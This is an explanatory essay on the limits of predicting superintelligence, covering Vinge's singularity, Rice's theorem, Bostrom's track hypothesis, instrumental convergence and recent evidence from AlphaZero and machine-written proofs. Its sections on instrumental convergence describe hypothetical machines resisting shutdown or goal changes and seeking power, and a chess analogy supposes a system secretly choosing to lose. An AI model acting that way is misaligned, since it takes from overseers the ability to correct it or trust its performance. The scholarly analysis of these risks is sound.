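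Watching a system before releasing it would give only limited help in predicting what it will do later. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an observer who can see only what an AI does and what happens next. Two systems with different internal models of the world can behave identically in every situation the observer has seen and then make different choices in a new one. The paper distinguishes *strong predictability*, where the observer can rule out all decisions but one, from *weak predictability*, where the observer can rule out at least one. An engineer who wants to know that a machine will not disable its off switch needs only weak predictability, as long as disabling the switch is the decision that can be ruled out, and Yampolskiy's proof does not rule out this kind of prediction.

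Chess also makes it unusually easy to predict the outcome from a known goal, because there are two players, the rules never change, and everyone knows which player is stronger. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives three reasons why past data may be a poor guide when capable AI systems act among others who adapt to them. The situation has never occurred before, predictions change the behavior they are about, and the number of possible combinations explodes. The paper is about AI systems predicting everyone else, but people trying to predict AI systems would face the same difficulties. If three superintelligences wanted three incompatible things, knowing all their goals would not be enough to predict which one would succeed.

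Many people who stress unpredictability still forecast outcomes with some confidence. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), those who expect a superintelligence to escape human control think nobody can say exactly what it would do, but they tend to predict that human civilization would not survive. These views are consistent if they mean Vingean uncertainty, but not if they mean that people can know nothing about what comes afterwards.

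### When people design only the first machine

Machine succession provides a separate argument that a superintelligence would be unpredictable. In a 2001 interview, Vinge said that things would be very different soon after the first machine of human-level intelligence, and that what followed would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us". If people specified the first machine and each machine designed the next, every feature that people chose would have passed through nine machine designers by the tenth machine.

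Small risks of losing a feature add up over many generations. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of preserving some feature that people gave the first machine, such as a rule against deceiving them. After the 49 generations in the earlier example of Chalmers's argument, the chance that the feature has survived is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61%. If each generation has a 95% chance of preserving it, the chance is about 8%.

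Errors can grow much faster than that. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, from the research group AI Impacts, gives a physical example. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an uncertainty that started at the size of an atom is now as large as the disks. If errors in predicting successive designs grew this fast, even a nearly perfect description of the first machine would be useless for predicting the machine a dozen generations later.

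But errors don't have to grow without limit. Suppose each generation multiplies the error it inherits by k and adds a new error of size e. If k is 5, the total grows exponentially, as in pinball. If k is 0.5, the total never exceeds e/(1 − k), or 2e. Photocopies of photocopies get steadily worse because each one keeps the old flaws and adds new ones, but a digital file can survive thousands of copies because a computer can detect and correct the errors in each.

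Stable goals could play this correcting role. A machine with a goal has a reason to build successors that share it, although it may be unsure how they would turn out. If the goal survives, the designs can become unrecognisable without making the outcome much harder to predict, because each new machine would be better at reaching the same goal. Compounding is therefore a strong argument for unpredictable outcomes only if the goals drift.

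Nobody knows whether successors would keep the original AI's goals. Whatever goals today's AI models have are spread across billions of weights, so a designer has no separate file of goals to compare with the original. Under one proposal, an AI would pursue what humanity would want if people were smarter and more inclined to agree, and would keep that goal through every round of self-improvement. Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, reports that most critics of the proposal thought it infeasible. They had good reason to doubt it, but they did not measure how fast goals decay, so k could be above or below 1.

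Cortese suggested avoiding the problem by keeping human intelligence close to that of the machines. Before each improvement to itself, the AI would have to raise human intelligence to the level it was about to reach, and test that the two were equal. People would then face each new generation as near equals, and Moravec's plan to ride the curve would become a requirement of the design. However, Cortese notes that rewiring a brain too quickly might break the continuity between a person's past and future selves, while software has no comparable limit. Waiting for people would therefore slow the machines down, and a company competing with others would have a strong incentive not to wait.

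Compounding also affects forecasts of how powerful the machines will be. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become three times or six times more efficient each year. The estimates differ by only a factor of two, but over ten years the difference grows to a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. They warn that with growth like this, even the middle forecast may not be much use for making decisions.

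### What Rice's theorem rules out

Computer science seems to offer a proof of unpredictability that doesn't depend on how intelligent anyone is. In 1936 Turing showed that no procedure can solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as "it sometimes outputs the number 7". *Rice's theorem* states that for any such property, no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has it.

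Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this kind of reasoning to harm:

1. Suppose someone has a checker that can tell, for any program, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T that runs in isolation, so that it can't harm anyone. Write a new program that first runs T and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
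4. The checker would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since T can be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof of Rice's theorem, which uses the same argument with any other property in place of harm.

The proof is valid, but it only rules out a checker that works for every program. It doesn't follow that any particular program is unpredictable. A program that prints "hello" and stops is completely predictable. Rice's theorem also applies to spreadsheets and phone apps as much as to superintelligence, so it can't explain why superintelligence would be harder to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people are right to feel confident that their phone apps won't start a nuclear war, even without a proof. They doubt that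 anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence, but this doubt comes from how complex and adaptable such a system would be, not from the theorem.

The *busy beaver*, one of their own examples, shows the difference. It is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify it. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 programs with only five internal states would run forever, but they still couldn't prove it. In 2024, volunteers in an online project called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case of that size. Slightly larger programs can still run far too long for anyone to follow step by step. A six-state program found in 2010 writes more than 10^18,267 symbols before it stops.

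Engineers can also choose to build only programs they know how to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its makers intend, but point out that people could assemble an endless range of provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proven safe. They therefore want developers to build alignment into the architecture instead of testing for it afterwards. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued eight years earlier that formal proofs of safety work only for very restricted programs, such as train schedulers, and that such a machine could not help with epidemics or climate change. This objection is serious, and nobody builds today's leading models from proven parts, but it is a practical obstacle that might be overcome,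 unlike Rice's theorem.

Fox (2024) notes in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem applies only to the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't cover every property that people care about. Whether a machine keeps a secret, for example, also depends on how it works. It might write the secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer, but anyone watching the memory would have seen the secret. Intelligence probably depends on speed as well, since a chatbot that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem alone does not settle whether a general test for such traits is possible, though he suspects that there is none for containment.

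A more relevant limit is that some programs have no shortcut, so the only way to find out what they do is to run them. Genewein and colleagues think this may be true of many questions about what a superintelligence could achieve. A superintelligence won't play provably perfect chess, because that would require a search too large for any computer. It could still play superbly by approximation, but we can learn little from the theory about how good approximations can get. They think nobody can say today whether a superintelligence could cure every disease or unify general relativity with quantum mechanics. But when they ask whether its abilities are fundamentally unpredictable, they answer "Not quite", because measurements of smaller systems can sometimes support a forecast where theory can't.

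### Would a predictable superintelligence still be one?

Cortese's paper, which he presented at a 2014 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, goes further than any of these arguments. He wrote that "to remove unpredictability from superintelligence is to remove superintelligence itself". He argued that the purpose of building such a machine is to have it think thoughts that people cannot, so it makes no sense to demand an accurate account of those thoughts beforehand.

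People can't predict a superintelligence's thoughts, but they can sometimes predict the results. If doctors could say in advance which molecule a superintelligence would propose as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, they wouldn't need the superintelligence. But they could still expect patients who took it to recover; otherwise they would have no reason to ask for it.

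## What can be predicted about a superintelligence all the same?

The strongest version of the claim that a superintelligence is unpredictable rules out even modest forecasts, such as expecting a drug to work without knowing its formula. This version drew the most objections in the 1998 exchange *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, for which Hanson invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Until then, the objection Vinge had heard more often was that nobody could build a machine with a human-level mind.

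### If people could know nothing, they could steer nothing

Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can tell how present actions will affect the world after superintelligence, nobody has a reason to try to make that world a good one. A laboratory choosing between two designs, for example, would have to treat them as equal if it knew nothing about the consequences of either. It would have to predict some difference to justify a choice, though a 31% chance of a good result with one design and a 30% chance with the other would be enough.

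This means that nobody can consistently hold the claim and also recommend precautions, though the claim may still be true, since the world might really be that hopeless. Vinge came close to doing both in his reply to the critics, where he wrote that if the transition is slow, thinking about what superhumans might be like is a matter of life and death.

### The track hypothesis

Bostrom also offered a way to make predictions about the world after superintelligence, which he called the *track hypothesis*:

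1. People will build the first superintelligence, or turn themselves into it, so they can influence what it values.
2. It will keep its most basic values. Bostrom thought the idea that a clever enough machine must rebel and find a worthier purpose was at most a fact about human psychology.
3. Its technology will be good enough to reshape the world to fit those values.
4. For each value, there is some state of the world that contains as much of it as possible.
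5. The world will therefore settle into one of a fairly small number of such states, one for each value that influential people are likely to hold when the machine is built.

A superintelligence's values fix the course of events through to the final outcome. Forecasting the distant future would therefore require working out who will build the machine and what they will want.

Bostrom did not think this would give a detailed picture. People who knew that the machine would maximise pleasure might still be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, or to imagine what living in that world would be like. He accepted that posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, but he thought people could still predict much of posthumans' behaviour.

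The first step is the weakest. Bostrom said that a superintelligence would get unintended values only if its builders made a serious mistake. He could imagine one whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, but he couldn't see why anyone would choose to build it. But if a machine's goals are spread across billions of weights, as in today's models, its builders could easily make a mistake and would find it hard to notice.

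The hypothesis also works best if there is a *singleton*, a decision-making agency with effective control at the highest level and no rival able to oppose it. If two companies built equally powerful machines with different values, the machines might fight or strike a bargain, and the world could end up on neither track. Bostrom suspected there might not be several competing agents, but if there were, he expected that we could use economics to predict some of their behavior.

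Finally, few people value only one thing. Suppose influential people care about ten things, such as pleasure, fairness and privacy, and give each low, medium or high importance. That allows 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Many would lead to similar worlds, but expecting only "a fairly small number" of tracks looks optimistic.

### Insects and abstract thought

Other critics criticized Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. In a mailing-list discussion, the programmer Hal Finney chose an even simpler animal, the insect. An insect probably doesn't understand anything, so instead of asking whether it understands people, Finney asked whether the model of the world built into its instincts still works when people are around.

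Animals can often respond correctly to humans without understanding them. A butterfly avoids all large animals, which is the right response to humans because some of them try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without predicting anything else about them. Finney concluded that we might predict a few simple things about posthumans, at the level we can understand, without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

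Natural selection shaped the insects' instincts over many generations by killing those that got things wrong, whereas nobody has any experience of superintelligence. The insects' model of people also fails when people do something new, such as putting out poisoned bait. We therefore can't use Finney's argument to work out which of our own expectations are reliable.

Hanson thought the goldfish analogy wrongly assumed that minds form a ladder on which none can understand anything much higher up. He argued that the most important step by far is gaining the ability to think abstractly, which humans have and goldfish lack. A mind with that ability can learn about minds very different from itself if someone explains them in enough detail.

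Hanson admitted that understanding future minds might require concepts nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think people couldn't develop these concepts or have them explained. Researchers had learned a lot about quantum computers, for example, after only a few years of serious work. Groups also understand things that none of their members understands alone. He therefore thought our view of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual," rather than stopping at a wall.

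This is a good argument that people could come to understand a superintelligence, but a weaker one that they could predict it. The best explanation might come from the superintelligence itself, which can't explain anything until it exists. Still, if predictions become less reliable gradually rather than all at once, a forecast for the first year might be worth making even if one for the first century is not.

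Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and he described a kind of superhuman mind that would fit Hanson's view. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the same could be true of a superhuman one. The part that makes the decisions might be no deeper than a person, but it would draw on so much unconscious work that it would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People could perhaps follow its decisions without being able to tell where its hunches came from. Vinge said this more level-headed view had become more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years, though his intuition still favored the strong claim.

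### What physics and mathematics rule out

The physicist Michael Nielsen defined prediction as giving some possible futures a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. By this definition, ruling out a single possibility counts as a prediction.

Physics limits what a superintelligence could do. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no machine will ever break the light-speed limit. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the Earth's diameter. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, that would feel like nearly twelve hours. If its computers were on opposite sides of the planet, it couldn't think as a single mind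 at full speed, and the two halves would be more like people who write each other letters.

People can also discover new limits without discovering new physics. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen used this example to argue that forecasting is not pointless even if a superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, because people still have much to learn about what those laws allow.

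Mathematics also sets limits. The Succinct Circuit Value problem is to find the output of a circuit of simple logical switches, given a compact recipe for the circuit instead of its full diagram. A short recipe can describe a circuit with 2¹⁰⁰ switches, or about 10³⁰. A computer that worked through 10¹⁸ switches a second would need about 40,000 years to finish that circuit, and 42 billion years for one with 2¹²⁰ switches.

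Mathematicians have proved that every program for an ordinary computer shows this kind of growth for some circuits. Most researchers believe the same is true of quantum computers, but nobody has proved it, so Nielsen went too far when he wrote that the proof covers them. As with Rice's theorem, the result concerns the hardest cases, and a superintelligence might solve many individual circuits quickly.

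Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity, any goal that people could state and objectively measure would be attainable, but he accepted that Nielsen had found good examples of clear goals that are not. Nielsen conceded that such limits are arguably not very interesting. Knowing that no machine will send messages into the past doesn't help us predict whether there will still be governments, jobs or people, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about that.

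### How much of the claim survived

In 1993 Vinge wrote of "the unknowable", a world about which people can know nothing. By 1998 he claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, and he called this a mild form of the claim. Bostrom, Finney, Hanson and Nielsen could all have accepted the later wording without changing their arguments.

Vinge's new, narrower claim keeps most of what he had said about understanding but gives up nearly all of the unpredictability claim. Nielsen remarked that understanding something doesn't necessarily make it predictable. We know how dice work, for example, but not how they will land. Conversely, Finney's insects avoid people successfully without understanding them. So progress could become much harder to understand while many forecasts remained good.

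Hanson replied to Vinge that he was mostly satisfied Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and that their main disagreement was now about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of progress. Vinge thought machines could change that much within a few years of surpassing us. Nine days later, Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

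That complaint is a little unfair, because speed affects prediction. Forecasters can correct their mistakes as they go if the change takes a century, but not if it takes a month. But this argument is about how fast machines improve one another, and gives no independent reason to think the results are unknowable.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess shows how well people can predict a result when they can't predict the moves. If one player's rating is D points higher than the opponent's, the expected score per game is

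E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

- With no advantage, D is 0, and E is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.
- With an advantage of 400 points, E is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.
- With an advantage of 800 points, E is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

In a match of 100 games, the 800-point favorite should therefore score about 99. The formula's only input is the difference in ratings, so a spectator who doesn't know how a bishop moves could make this forecast. Even a grandmaster who had studied the favorite for years couldn't list the moves it would play.

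But the formula applies only if both players want to win. Suppose the favorite might have a secret reason to lose, and can lose at will. Its expected score is then 0.99p, where p is the probability that it is playing to win. At p = 0.9, the expected score is still 0.89. At p = 0.5 it is 0.495, so the spectator can predict the winner only about as well as by tossing a coin. Raising the favorite's advantage to 1,200 points increases this only to 0.4995, because greater ability improves the forecast only if the spectator knows what the favorite is using it for.

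LessWrong applies the same condition to superintelligence. If people can predict its goals, they can predict that it will probably achieve them, even without knowing how. Most predictions about "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence designed to be good for people, are of this kind.

The forecast has other limits. The goal has to be possible, since not even a perfect player can checkmate anyone with only a king. Ratings also come from past games, and a machine that doesn't exist yet has no record. And the formula predicts only the score. In chess it hardly matters if the winner sacrifices a queen, but if a superintelligence has the goal of curing cancer, people will care a great deal about what it sacrifices, and they can't learn that from a forecast that it will succeed.

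### When nobody knows the goal

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals (things they want for their own sake) would share some instrumental goals (things they want as a means), such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. If the thesis is true, people can predict part of what a superintelligence will do without knowing its final goals.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* introduces the idea with an explorer on a distant planet who finds a structure of giant metal pipes and superconducting cables that carry high-voltage currents. The explorer can't tell whether the aliens who built it wanted to make cars or computers. But the explorer would guess that someone built it for a purpose, because pipes and electricity are useful for making many things.

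Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) as the thesis's most prominent advocates. Bostrom called a goal convergent and instrumental if achieving it would make an agent more likely to succeed at a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. In one of the usual examples, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to keep running, because it can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. In another, a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to making fewer. Agents also have a reason to acquire money, materials and information, which help with almost any project.

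Self-improvement is also on the list. The first claim behind the Singularity is that machines would take over the design of later machines, but Good's argument left out their motive. The thesis would supply one, because if greater intelligence helps with nearly every goal, a machine would have a reason to improve itself or build a better successor almost regardless of what it wanted.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory. He imagined an agent called Sia and gave every possible world a random score for how much Sia would like it. The scores were independent and equally likely to be above or below the average by any given amount. He then asked whether Sia's desires would be more likely to favor some kinds of action than others.

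If Sia has only two possible acts, random desires favor each one half the time. Any set of scores that makes the first act better can be reversed, so that the worlds Sia liked most become the ones it likes least. The second act is then better, and the reversed scores were just as likely as the originals. So if Sia can only let someone switch it off or resist, random desires are equally likely to favor either act.

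In more complicated choices, Gallow did find three biases. One favors acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose one certain outcome or either of two gambles, each with four equally likely outcomes. The outcomes' scores follow a bell curve. A gamble's value is the average of four scores, which is usually less extreme than a single score. Extreme values are more likely to be the highest, so the certain outcome is the best choice about 40% of the time and each gamble about 30%.

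Another bias favors acts that leave more choices for later. If one path leads to a single outcome and the other lets Sia pick from three, the best of the four outcomes will be on the second path three times out of four. The last bias is towards keeping the same desires, as Bostrom expected. Gallow found no bias towards anything else on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He concluded that these biases give at most weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

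This objection is strong against the idea that convergence follows from rationality alone, but weaker against predictions about real machines, because developers won't pick goals at random from all possible desires. They train AI systems to write software, do research and make money, and computing power helps with all of these. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's point by arguing that the case for power-seeking needs more substantial assumptions, including some about how developers build the systems. Those assumptions may well be true, but they need evidence about AI to support them, because they don't follow from the definition of a rational agent.

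Tarsney offers a partial defense of the thesis. He treats an agent's choice as a decision tree, in which every option leads to further options and finally to an outcome, and he thinks of power roughly as the ability to bring about what one wants. If one option lets an agent reach outcomes a, b or c and another only a or b, no set of goals can make the second option better. But if one option leads to a or b and the other to c or d, neither offers more power in a sense that holds for all goals, and the thesis stops being useful. An agent that can either get rich or win an election might be in this position, and to predict its choice people would have to know what it wants.

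Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank every set of options, so the thesis often predicts nothing. He argues that it is more useful for predicting an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Such power would let the agent reach almost any outcome, including nearly everything its other options offer. The forecast is therefore most reliable for the most powerful machines, which are also the ones people most want to forecast. But it depends on the machine having that chance and consistently choosing whatever best serves its goals. Tarsney assumes this consistency but doubts a common argument that every highly optimised agent must have it.

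Other philosophers question the links between goals and means. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means. A natural answer is that something promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but that requires a baseline for comparison. If a machine has already built a hundred factories that will make paperclips without it, staying switched on may add very little to its chance of success.

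*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) challenges the example that Gallow accepted, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that has dropped a goal is no longer failing to pursue anything it wants. The paperclip machine could still foresee that changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips, so it would have some reason to resist the change. The dispute is over whether it would be irrational not to resist.

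Even if we correctly predict the means a machine will use, we may not be able to predict what happens to people. In the 1998 exchange, Nielsen compared superintelligent machines and humans with humans and bacteria, which can both be called the dominant species because they mostly occupy different niches. A machine seeking resources might seek ones we don't use. Vinge agreed this was possible, and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he warned that second-rate and third-rate superintelligences might still have to stay on Earth with us.

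### What each prediction depends on

A forecaster needs to assume very little to say what a superintelligence can't do, and much more to say what it will do.

| What people want to predict | How well they can predict it | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and mathematical limits | Well, but the limits leave open most of what people care about | Current physics is right, and the proofs apply to the machine |
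| Success at a known goal | Well, but without the method or the side effects | People really do know the goal, it is possible, and no rival can prevent it |
| Common means, such as gaining resources | As a tendency, strongest if the machine could gain almost total power | The machine pursues its goals consistently, and those means serve them |
| Exact actions | Poorly, except where there is only one sensible option | The machine is more capable than the forecaster, who can't run a copy of it |
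| Values after many redesigns | Nobody knows | Each machine would have to pass its values on accurately to the next |

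## Can people foresee and understand the superhuman systems that exist already?

Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and in October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of machine-written papers that claim to settle open problems in mathematics. These systems let us test some of the claims about unpredictability on real machines instead of relying on analogies with animals, though neither achievement makes a machine superintelligent.

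### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its play for ideas that people don't have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. The study bears on Hanson's claim that people could learn even very alien concepts from a good enough explanation.

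They found the concepts as follows:

1. AlphaZero represents a chess position internally as thousands of numbers. The researchers defined a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in the position.
2. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it chose with worse lines from the same search, and looked for weights that gave the chosen line the higher score at every step.
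3. Many sets of weights could pass this test, so they took the one with the smallest total size. This makes most of the weights zero and leaves out irrelevant information.

Suppose AlphaZero used only three numbers, which are (3, 1, 5) in the line it chose and (1, 4, 5) in a line it rejected. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 3 and 1, so they pick out something that the chosen line has more of. The weights (0, 1, 0) give 1 and 4, so they fail. (The researchers also reversed the test, to find things that a good plan avoids.)

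Many of the concepts the researchers found were ordinary chess ideas or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, they took, for each concept, an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in positions involving that concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns in human games could describe those concepts as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games.

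Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's answers, with the continuations it had calculated but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
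|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king, so the detour is not the waste of time it appears to be. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game, but White would be losing if the pawn had not moved. A strong player can follow this plan after seeing it, though the grandmaster didn't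 find it.

Schut and colleagues call the human test a proof of concept, and four players are too few to show more than that. With four puzzles per concept, one unusually easy puzzle can change a score by 25 percentage points. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The players may have just learned to look for strange moves, although the researchers think world champions already do that.

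The results still fit Hanson's view better than the goldfish analogy, because a goldfish wouldn't improve after seeing a dozen examples. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, also found many human chess concepts inside the program, so it was not completely alien even though it had learned without us. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples. Nobody tested whether people could learn the others, and the researchers admit that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts.

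Chess is also an unusually good subject for such lessons. A single diagram shows everything relevant about a position, and a player can test an idea by playing it out. A superintelligence's idea about biology or politics might have no such compact examples. Time would be another problem if machines were designing their successors. DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017, and the study appeared in 2025. If each generation took three months, nearly thirty would have passed in between. Much of that delay was unrelated to the difficulty of the concepts, but people would have to learn much faster to keep up.

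The study also required a finished AlphaZero. It provides evidence that people can understand some superhuman ideas afterwards, but not about whether anyone could have foreseen them.

### Proofs that people can check without following them

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a solution to a 1940s problem in operator algebras.

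OpenAI chose the problem for every run, so it knew the goal exactly, but it still had to run the model to find out which problems the model could solve. People who know a machine's goal can predict whether it will succeed only if they also know roughly how capable it is.

Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, which checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. The author can mark a missing step with the word "sorry", but the proof then counts as unfinished. OpenAI had released ten earlier results in August, and Quartz (2026) reported that their Lean files contained no "sorry".

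If the proof checker Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem is true as the author stated it, apart from the small risk of a fault in Lean itself. The reader doesn't have to trust the machine that found the proof or understand why the proof works. A human referee can miss an error in a long proof, but Lean checks every step, even when the proof comes from a superhuman mathematician that wants to deceive people.

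The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not mean what people think. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. Someone who forgot this could get Lean to accept a proof that a − b + b does not always equal a, which is true of Lean's subtraction but not of the ordinary subtraction they had in mind. Mathematicians therefore still have to read the definitions and the theorem, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

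Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers that the mathematician who keeps the list of problems hadn't known about. Lean would accept correct formal versions of those old proofs too.

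Readers most lack the idea behind the proof. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, partly so that they can use the same method elsewhere. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an account by Melissa Lee, who wrote about the release for *The Conversation*. One of her senior colleagues tried to read a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. It was so unclear that he would have rejected it at once if a journal had sent it to him for review, though the argument might still be correct.

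### How many of the manuscripts hold up

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. For the rest, readers depend on OpenAI's own checks and whatever checking human experts have had time to do. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification.

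The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) and the other two relied on it. The company also revised 14 others to repair proofs, statements and citations. OpenAI says its own audit found these problems. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it is weak evidence of how many errors remain, because thorough review of a major result can take months or years.

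Independent mathematicians have confirmed few of the claims. An advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted on how to publish the work, said that the batch includes solutions to hundreds of open questions but did not endorse the findings. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI withheld its prompts and the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants people to treat the claim that one agent solved these problems from one prompt as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results. His objection concerns how the model found the proofs, which does not affect whether a Lean proof is valid.

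In mathematics, people can sometimes rely on a superhuman answer that they don't understand. Few other fields allow anything similar. Doctors can test a machine's new drug without knowing how it works, but a trial takes years and detects only the effects they measure. No test of a plan to reorganise a country's economy is nearly as good as carrying it out. A superintelligence could give people proofs they can trust, but they couldn't trust its plans, which would affect their lives more.

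### Forecasts of dates and scores

So far, people can check only forecasts about the approach to superintelligence. These should be easier to get right than forecasts about the world after it, because humans still do much of the work of developing AI during the approach.

Early predictions of when superhuman intelligence would arrive did badly. Good's date, the end of the twentieth century, passed more than 25 years ago. Vinge's 1993 estimate of thirty years ran out in 2023, though his wider window, from 2005 to 2030, is still open.

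More detailed forecasts have done better. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a blog post about how AI would develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it remarkably accurate but lists some misses. He expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't come. The first two errors were about timing, but the propaganda error was about what people would do with the technology, and a different date might not fix it.

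In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several others published *AI 2027*, a scenario for 2025 to 2027. In February 2026, he and his co-author Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, two years of events in the scenario would take about 37 months, so a milestone set for April 2027 would arrive around May 2028.

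Part of the forecasters' error was about the present, because they thought that AI was already speeding up programmers considerably in early 2025. METR then published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. AI Futures Project now estimates that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had assumed for the beginning of the year. However, one of the graders wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies were earning more than the scenario had predicted.

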